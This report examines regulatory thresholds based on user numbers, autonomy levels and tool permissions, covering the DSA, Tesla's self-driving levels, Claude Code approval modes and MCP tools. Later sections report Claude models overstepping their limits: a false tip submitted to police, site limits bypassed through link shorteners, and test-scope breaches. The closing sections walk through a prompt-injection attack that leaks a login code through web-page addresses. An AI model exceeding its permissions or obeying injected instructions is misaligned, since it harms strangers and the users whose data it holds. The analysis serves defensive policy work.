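Revenue is only a rough measure of how many people use a company's products, and some laws set thresholds based on user numbers instead. The best-developed example is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry other people's content. Its strictest tier covers online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

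### Forty-five million users

The threshold is about 10% of the EU's population. According to the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), legislators thought that services with this much reach cause harms different in scope from those of smaller services. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population rises or falls by 5%, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025, the population had grown by 2.7 million.

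This link to population keeps inflation from eroding the threshold as it eroded the $10,000 bank rule. But 10% is still a judgement, and it applies to the EU as a whole. A service used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would have fewer than 40 million users, so it could dominate a national election and stay out of the strictest tier.

Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that anyone who sees a platform's content counts as a user, even without an account, a click or a purchase. Companies should leave out bots where they can and count each person only once, but they may not track people to do so. They can ignore accidental visits. The shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, according to the European Commission.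 Those figures don't show how many different people use the site.

Every platform and search engine has basic duties under the DSA, and designation adds more. A designated company must assess the risks its service poses, including to elections, children and public health, and take steps to reduce those risks. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit, keep a public archive of its advertisements, give approved researchers access to data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. It has four months to comply. The Commission has fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

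### Zalando's two numbers

Zalando, a fashion retailer in Berlin, sells its own stock online and lets other companies sell through the same site. Only the second business counts as a platform, because the DSA covers content that comes from others. In 2023 Zalando published two user figures. About 83.3 million people a month used the whole site. To estimate how many used the partner business, the company multiplied that figure by the partners' 37% share of sales, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU retailers get online platforms regulation clarification*:

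83.3 million × 0.37 ≈ 30.8 million

The Commission used the larger figure and designated Zalando in April 2023. Zalando sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025. The court held that a user is anyone who has seen the partners' products, whether or not they bought one. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen them, partly because it used the same product page for an item that it and a partner both sold, so the Commission could count all of them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025).

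A rough calculation supports the court. Suppose 37% of the products people looked at came from partners, and each visitor looked at products at random. A visitor who looked at two products would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one from a partner (1 − 0.63²), which would mean about 50 million users if everyone looked at two. A visitor who looked at ten would have a 99% chance. Real shoppers are less random, but Zalando's estimate would be right only if people typically looked at a single product.

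Zalando also objected that the number of users is a poor measure of risk. It checks everything its partners post. Zalando reported that over about five weeks in 2023, when it offered 1.8 million items, users sent it 414 complaints, two of which led to a removal. The court replied that a marketplace of this size can bring dangerous or illegal goods to a significant part of the population. Zalando looks like a false positive on its own figures, though five weeks is a short record and customers can't spot every unsafe product. Tiering by user numbers also puts Wikipedia, with 151 million users, in the same tier as TikTok, with 136 million.

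Zalando also complained that some rivals had counted visitors while others counted logged-in customers. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) agrees that the published figures are not always comparable. The court left each company to choose a reliable method, as long as it doesn't produce an underestimate. An overestimate matters less, because designation depends only on which side of the threshold a service falls. Companies have good reason to keep precise records, since the Commission can count doubtful cases against them.

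The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's figure. It found for itself that Pornhub had more than 45 million users and that Stripchat had fallen below that number, which ended Stripchat's designation. To set supervisory fees, it used estimates from the data firms SensorTower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, General Court, 2025). The court accepted such estimates but annulled the fees for TikTok and Meta because the Commission should have set out its counting method in a separate legal act.

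The Commission has appealed against the fee rulings, and Zalando has appealed against its designation. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, reported in August that whether some smaller services cross the threshold could still depend on the unclear counting method. User numbers are still easier to check from outside than training compute, because data firms can estimate a website's traffic without its owner's help but can't observe a training run.

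### ChatGPT's search function

OpenAI publishes a DSA user figure only for the part of ChatGPT that searches the web. Search Engine Land reported that this function averaged 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. A six-month average lags when a service grows this fast, so the monthly number had probably passed 45 million before the average did. The average reached 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI reported about 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

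The Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service for searching, in principle, all websites. A Commission spokesman said language models needed a "case-by-case" analysis, as quoted in The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. On 31 August 2026, ten months after OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer prompts, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

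ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier. The extra duties apply from January 2027, more than two years after OpenAI launched the search function. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the latest figure as 185.6 million users, or about 41% of the EU's population.

Users of ChatGPT's search function are hard to count because ChatGPT runs searches automatically. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that 46% of prompts trigger a search. Like Zalando's 37%, this is not a share of people. If each prompt independently had a 46% chance of triggering a search, someone who sent five prompts a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.54⁵). But some people use ChatGPT only to tidy up their emails and may never trigger a search.

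OpenAI could also lower the count by training ChatGPT to answer more questions from memory. Fewer people would then count as search users, although just as many would rely on the answers. This hardly matters for ChatGPT, which has four times as many users as the threshold, but a chatbot with 60 million EU users could fall above or below it.

Lorente and Gardhouse would close this gap by also treating answers a model generates without searching the web as searches, since a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need. That stretches the definition a long way, because a model running offline on a laptop would then be a search engine.

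Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest an easier way to bring all of ChatGPT under supervision. OpenAI now has to assess risks from its search service and any "related systems", which may include the chat function. If the Commission agrees that they do, the whole product will be supervised because of its number of search users. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so the outcome is uncertain.

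### Ten thousand businesses and a million visitors

Reach is also one of the Annex XIII criteria for designating models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is weaker than the one for training compute because it settles only one of several criteria.

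The threshold of 10,000 business users is also low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03% of them, while the DSA's threshold is 10% of the population. A bank with 100,000 employees and a design studio with two each count as one business user. The annex also lists the number of registered end users, but gives no threshold for it.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio the systems produce, and offer a free tool that detects the marks. Legislators later postponed the law's start date from January to August 2026.

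Counting users only partly suits the aim of this rule. A popular image generator can produce many unmarked fakes, so it makes sense to start with the largest providers. But the damage from a single fake depends on how many people see it. Someone can make a convincing video of a politician with a program that has 5,000 users, then post it on a platform with 100 million.

### Harms that grow with the audience

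User numbers are a good proxy for harms that add up over many separate incidents. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million answers, and each user asks 30 questions a month. It would give such advice about four times a year with 10,000 users and 16,200 times a year with 45 million. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake to everyone until its developer fixes it, whereas different doctors make different mistakes.

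The effect of manipulation similarly grows with the number of users. A chatbot that changed the vote of one user in 500 would change 20 votes if it had 10,000 users and 90,000 if it had 45 million, which could decide a close national election. Dependence may grow even faster than the number of users. If a small service fails, its customers can switch to a rival, but if a large one fails, its rivals may not have enough chips to take on tens of millions of people in one afternoon.

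All these harms also depend on how much each person relies on the service. Under the DSA, someone who glances at a page of shoes counts the same as someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening. As people hand more decisions to AI, the threshold of 45 million users will correspond to more hazard than it did in 2022, even if the population stays the same. Hours of use would measure reliance more closely, but companies would have to record more about their users to report them.

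User numbers are a poor proxy for the risk of deliberate attacks, since an attacker needs only one account. A larger audience probably includes more people with bad intentions, but a large company can also afford to watch for them. User numbers also miss models that a developer uses only internally, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

### New services and downloaded models

A regulator can count a service's users only after it launches. The shopping site Temu opened its EU marketplace in April 2023, and the Commission designated it 13 months later. By October 2024, Temu was reporting 93.7 million monthly users. The Commission considers 13 months fast for a designation, and it may be fast enough for a marketplace, since Temu can remove a dangerous toy from sale at any time. But rules on how a developer trains an AI model or guards it against theft would come too late if they applied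 only a year after release.

The delay is shorter when a company adds AI to a service that already has a large audience. X was in the strictest tier before it offered the chatbot Grok, so the Commission could open an investigation into Grok in January 2026 without first counting Grok's users. A start-up with an equally risky chatbot would have needed a large audience before the Commission could do the same.

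The users of open-weight models are hard to count. Websites that host the models can record downloads, but a company may download a model once and build it into an app for ten million people, while an automated testing system may download the same file hundreds of times a day without serving any users. People also compress the models, rename them and pass on copies. Since users don't have to register, a model could have no registered business users under Annex XIII even if half the businesses in Europe relied on it.

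Regulators could instead count the users of each app built on an open model. That would cover much of the harm that grows with the number of users, because most people will use the model through an app. It would miss anyone who runs a copy on their own computer, where no company can see the prompts.

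## Autonomy levels, from self-driving cars to AI agents

A count of users doesn't show how closely they check what an AI system does. A thousand people who let an AI agent pay their bills overnight may miss more mistakes than a million who read each answer before acting on it. Engineers have graded human supervision of cars since 2014, on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

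California's regulators use the version of the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of vehicle engineers. Its scale divides three jobs between the driver and the car:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
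| 1 | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car signals |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead is Level 1. At Level 2 the car also steers, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for a warning. The biggest change comes at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over at a signal. A system for slow motorway traffic is one example. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop if it runs into trouble, but it works only in certain conditions, such as within one city centre. A Level 5 car can go anywhere a reasonably skilled person could drive.

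The manufacturer assigns a car's level according to what it designed the system to do, because SAE International thinks it is impossible to write a set of tests that would determine the level. The owner has to look up the level in the manual. A driver who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it the whole time.

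The levels don't rank cars by danger either. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on closed tracks, where there is little to hit. A Level 2 car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour with a bored driver is probably more dangerous. SAE International meant the scale as a shared vocabulary and attached no duties to it, but regulators made Level 3 a regulatory threshold.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving at Level 2

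In California, manufacturers need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars at Level 3 or above on public roads. Until 2026 they also had to report every time self-driving mode was switched off during testing. Neither rule applies to Level 2 cars.

In late 2020 Tesla began piloting software that drives on city streets, part of a package it sold as Full Self-Driving. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the software couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones. A month later it repeated that the package did not make its cars autonomous.

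Records released by the California DMV (2021) describe a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021, when Tesla's pilot had 824 cars and employees drove all but 71 of them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year, but CJ Moore, from Tesla, told the DMV that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". To move to a higher level, the cars would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions. The whole pilot had covered about 153,000 miles. Tesla told the DMV it was still firmly at Level 2, and it had promised to apply for a permit if it ever developed a Level 3 feature.

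Tesla's Level 2 classification was right by SAE International's definition, because drivers had to watch the road at all times. But that definition lets the manufacturer decide when a feature moves above Level 2. Tesla could improve the software every month and give it to more people, and the feature would stay at Level 2 as long as the company designed it for a driver who keeps watching. By autumn 2022, about 160,000 drivers in North America had access to it, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*. That was nearly 200 times as many as in the March 2021 pilot.

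Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, reported in January 2022 that the California DMV was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate Tesla's software. More than 60 companies held California testing permits at the time, while Tesla's customers used the software outside the permit system.

### A ruling on the name

The DMV had more success against Tesla's advertising. In April 2021 it wrote to Tesla to confirm that the city-streets feature was Level 2. From May, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed a case against Tesla's licences, and an administrative law judge heard it in July 2025.

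The judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that December that the department would suspend only the dealer licence, and only if Tesla failed to deal with the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing and kept both licences, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported in February.

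The DMV won because the cars could not drive themselves, and they needed no permit for the same reason. A company that assigns its own level has good reason to report a low level to regulators and suggest a higher one in its advertising. The ruling made the advertising more accurate, but the software remained at Level 2.

### Rules that look past the label

In April 2026, California changed its definition of an autonomous vehicle. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as one that can operate at Level 3 or above or was designed with that goal. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the department can use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. A manufacturer can still call its system Level 2, but the DMV can now use this evidence to reach a different conclusion.

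The California DMV also stopped collecting reports of every time self-driving mode was switched off because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious test driver who took over at every school crossing would have generated more reports than a reckless one. Manufacturers now report only cases where a test driver took over because the system malfunctioned.

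Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has had a standing order on crash reports that covers Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones, so reporting doesn't depend on whether a system reaches Level 3. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies must report certain serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, even if it handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

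NHTSA found that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as fully automated, and others had done the reverse. Because companies had to report crashes involving either kind of system, these mistakes only put crashes in the wrong category. In a permit system, the same mistake could put a car in the wrong tier. But crash reports can't replace permits, because they arrive after the harm.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

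Researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for AI agents, and the same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares some of them. On one scale, the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On another, the user is a consultant at Level 3, and the agent does most of the planning. A law that referred to "Level 3 agents" would have to specify which scale it meant.

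The second of these scales comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted it and demands stricter governance at higher levels. It describes what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can step in |
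|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Approves important steps and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

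Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designs it to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must ask before every step has less autonomy than a program that only does sums but runs all night unattended.

### One coding agent at three levels

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several settings for approving the agent's actions. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a payment page, and the job takes 40 commands.

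When the developer must approve every command before it runs, the agent stops 40 times. This is closest to Level 1, where an agent may suggest actions but can't carry them out unasked. But Claude Code also does much of the planning, so someone could argue for Level 2.

In *auto mode*, a separate program checks each command. It lets safe ones run and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's own systems. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. The developer may hear from the agent once or not at all, which puts this mode at about Level 4.

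The developer can also turn off all the checks with an option whose name includes the word "dangerously". The agent then runs all 40 commands without asking. This is Level 5 in practice, although the developer can still interrupt and give new instructions, which the observer in Feng and colleagues' Level 5 cannot do.

The model, its training compute, its test scores and the files it can access are the same in all three cases. Carmakers take years to bring a car from Level 2 to Level 4, but a developer can switch Claude Code from manual approval to auto mode by pressing two keys.

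### How often users let the agent act alone

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' software built on its models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. For those with 750 sessions or more, the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

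Some of that rise may be because the people who kept using the product heavily wanted more automation from the beginning. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that part of the rise may also come from users changing the default, manual approval, to suit themselves as they got to know the tool.

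Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the agent's work between user messages.) They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. But a higher interruption rate could also mean they gave the agent harder work and it made more mistakes. California's reports on test drivers had the same ambiguity.

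The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and the increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. The time horizons METR measures, which run to many hours, support this conclusion.

These figures soon became outdated. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts turned off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. If a regulator had set a threshold at, say, half of all sessions without manual approval, Claude Code would probably have crossed it within weeks because of a product decision, without any change in the model.

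### What an approval is worth

Autonomy is a plausible proxy for accidents because a person who reviews an agent's work can correct it. How much that helps depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent takes n steps, a share e of them are harmful mistakes, and the reviewer catches a share c of those. If the steps are independent,

chance that at least one mistake gets through = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

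If an agent takes 50 steps with a 1% chance of a mistake at each, there is a 39% chance that at least one mistake remains when nobody reviews the work. A reviewer who caught nine mistakes in ten would cut that chance to about 5%.

Anthropic measured c in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used Claude Code in a practice environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the chance in the example falls only from 39% to 35%. The refusal rate also dropped during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

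Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Humans caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. The more autonomous setting was therefore safer, and a rule that tiers by autonomy would have ranked the two settings in the wrong order.

Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers let it work for longer. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and a developer protecting a live customer database might read more carefully. In real work, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people may choose manual approval for riskier jobs, which would explain part of that gap. The experiment is better evidence, and the difference it found is so large that more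 careful reviewers would probably reduce it but not eliminate it.

The type of review also matters. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, and most commands are harmless. Still, people seem to think about a single plan but click through 40 prompts, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Reviewing a plan is typical of Levels 2 and 3, so an agent at one of those levels may get more real correction than one that asks about every command.

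This supports some advice in Anthropic's February study. As *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises it, policymakers should ensure that people can intervene, rather than impose rigid controls. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that advice, but a law that required a person to approve every action would mostly lead people to click without checking.

### Harm with a person in charge

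Autonomy levels don't help with misuse, because human control makes an agent safer only if the human means well. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers can direct an agent step by step, carefully reviewing and approving every command, and the agent would be at Level 1. Similarly, an ordinary car is at Level 0 even when its driver steers it into a crowd.

A small amount of human involvement can also make an agent look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that some company safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money without help as a warning sign. An agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" once would not trigger that warning, but it is about as risky as one that needs no click.

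False positives are just as easy to find. An agent that sorts a photographer's holiday pictures overnight is at Level 5, but the worst it can do may be to misfile a picture. The level is a poor guide to hazard unless we also know what the agent can access. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat tools as a separate way to govern agents.

### Tiering by what agents and users do

A regulator could avoid the Tesla problem by judging an agent's level from evidence. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which an outside body would issue after testing. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may work with a given set of tools in a given environment. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the pass mark, it would be at Level 5. If not, they would repeat the test with a user approving its steps, then with a user advising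 it, and so on until it passed. They would determine the level from logs of what the user did.

This would be harder to game than a manufacturer's statement of intent, but it partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. An agent could complete easy tasks alone but need a collaborator for hard ones, so its level would depend on which tasks the tester chose. A certificate would also lapse whenever the developer added a tool, and agents change much more often than cars.

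Certifying an agent's autonomy level is also difficult because users can change it. If the certificate covers the highest level a product allows, Claude Code belongs at or near Level 5 for everyone, including people who approve each command. If it covers the default, users can leave the certified level within seconds by changing a setting. A certificate makes more sense for an installation whose settings are locked. Anthropic already lets a company's administrators set the default mode and turn auto mode off. A hospital could get a certificate for a locked agent and keep it valid, but a programmer working at home probably could not.

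Logs from real use would provide more current data. An agent's software can record each action, whether anyone approved it and how long the approval took. A regulator could ask companies what share of irreversible actions ran before a person had seen them, and put those with a high share in a stricter tier. An approval given half a second after a 20-line command appears shouldn't count as a review. Someone would have to define "irreversible", but Anthropic's automated check already has to classify each command that way.

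A company could game such a measure by adding prompts about trivial matters to make its users look busy. Planted mistakes like those in Anthropic's experiment would expose this, because users who click without reading would approve them. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The share of planted mistakes caught would also apply equally to human reviewers and automated checks, so a company that replaced careless clicking with a better check would move to a lighter tier.

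Outsiders would still depend on whoever holds the logs, as they do with training compute. Anthropic can count approvals across millions of sessions, and a large customer can count its own, but neither has to show a regulator those counts unless a law requires it. A person who runs an agent using an open-weight model and free software may keep no logs.

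## Tool access and permissions of AI agents

An agent can do only what its tools allow, even if it runs all night without approval. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's web-reading tool.

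The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older version of Anthropic's small model. It had live web access, and its job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the page's form to submit a false tip, writing that it had seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a report quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

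Anthropic says that all the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. But it did not discover the tip until 28 September, or tell the police until 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Both views are reasonable, because the harm was small but it was a spam filter, rather than Anthropic, that kept the tip from reaching a detective.

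Writing a plausible false tip takes very little skill, so no test of dangerous capabilities would have put Haiku 4.5 in a strict tier. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also took the quicker step of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with a far stronger model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Users can cut off a model's internet access after it is trained,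 whereas its training compute is fixed.

### What tools allow an agent to do

A language model only produces text, so it acts through *tools*, which are functions that other software runs at the model's request. The software gives the model a list of tools with each one's name, description and required inputs. To send an email, the model writes a request that names the email tool and supplies an address and a message. The software then sends the email and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A model can't send email, however capable it is, unless a tool on its list can do so.

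Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP *server* offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can use them. The tools fall into four classes according to what they allow:

| Class | Examples | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search an inbox, query a database | Nothing to undo, but the agent may now hold private information |
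| Reversible writing | Draft an email, edit a document that keeps old versions | The owner restores the earlier version |
| Irreversible action | Transfer cryptocurrency, delete a database that has no backup | The owner usually bears the loss |
| Reaching strangers or physical systems | Submit a form to the police, phone someone, steer a drone | People who never agreed to use the agent may bear the loss |

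A regulator could set an agent's tier by the highest class of action it can take, much as British drone rules depend on whether a drone has a camera as well as on its weight. But an action's class depends partly on where the agent is installed. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only in an office that makes nightly backups.

### Counting the tools on public lists

The AI Agent Index, an early survey of agents in use, documented 67 systems and found that about three quarters specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites that survey but counts tools instead of agents. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, used GitHub and the Smithery registry to collect 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

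A language model sorted the tools into those that read, those that reason (such as calculators) and those that act on something outside the agent. Fourteen people with machine-learning degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. About 51% of the tools read, 13% reason and 36% act, but the tools that act account for about 65% of downloads, up from 27% at the start of the period. Servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

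The shift towards action is probably real, but the 65% figure is uncertain. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download records, and downloads count installations, so they don't show whether an agent ever used a tool. The count also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two tools that read and eight that act, someone who installs it only to read adds four times as much to the "act" column as to the "read" column.

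In a later survey, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces. They put 85% of the tools outside software development, while Stein puts 33% outside software and IT. Stein left out servers that no GitHub user had starred and used broader categories, which may explain some of the difference. Either survey would give a regulator only a rough idea of how many agents can move money or contact the public.

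### Meta's Rule of Two and Singapore's framework

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sorts agents by combinations of access. It deals with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Meta calls this a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all language models. Until researchers find a reliable defence, it wants agents to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

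- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised, because a serious attack usually depends on all of them. The attacker's instructions come in through A, the agent collects something valuable through B, and the damage or the stolen data goes out through C. A person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

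Meta gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam message tells the agent to gather private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. Denying the agent access to real private data removes B, but an email assistant is of little use without access to the inbox. Letting the agent write only to trusted recipients, or having the owner check each draft, removes C.

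The order in which an agent uses its tools also matters. Meta says an agent can safely browse the web and then read internal files if it loses the ability to communicate before it opens the files. An inspector who only counted the agent's tools would find all three properties and put the agent in too strict a tier.

Meta's rule would not have stopped the false murder tip. Haiku 4.5 read pages written by strangers and could submit forms, but it apparently had no access to private data, so it had only two of the properties. Meta lists a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms without access to private data as an example of an acceptable design. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, spam or help for attackers. The rule mainly protects the people whose data and systems the agent can access. To protect strangers, a tiering scheme would need a separate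 condition for agents that can contact them.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance on AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to take responsibility. For an agent, limiting risks in advance largely means deciding what it can read and change.

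Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers any organisation that uses agents in Singapore, including those that buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. They therefore have a reason to limit their agents' access, even though adding a tool creates no new legal duty. The government updated the framework in May 2026, four months after publishing it, so it can at least revise its guidance quickly.

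### A leak through two reading permissions

Suppose an accountant lets an agent search her inbox and open web pages, which both belong to the reading class. She has not let it send email, submit forms or change files, so it looks like one of the safest agents in the office.

An attacker sends an accountant an email containing instructions for her AI agent, in white text on a white background. They tell the agent to find the latest login code in her inbox and open a page on the attacker's website whose address ends with that code. When the accountant asks the agent to summarise her morning's mail, it reads the attacker's message, finds the code 482913 and requests the page. Even if the page is blank, the attacker's server records the requested address, which gives the attacker the code.

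The same method works for longer texts. If an address can hold 2,000 characters, the agent can send out 100,000 characters of correspondence, roughly 17,000 words, in 50 requests.

An agent that can read an inbox and open web pages has all three properties that Meta considers risky in combination. The inbox exposes the agent to untrusted input, since anyone can write to it, and gives the agent access to private data. Opening a web page lets the agent communicate externally, because each request also sends data to the site's owner. For a travel assistant with similar access, Meta suggests limiting web requests to addresses that come from trusted sources.

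A rule that only stopped the agent from composing its own addresses would be too weak. The attacker could put ten links in the email, one for each digit, and tell the agent to open the links for 4, 8, 2, 9, 1 and 3 in that order.

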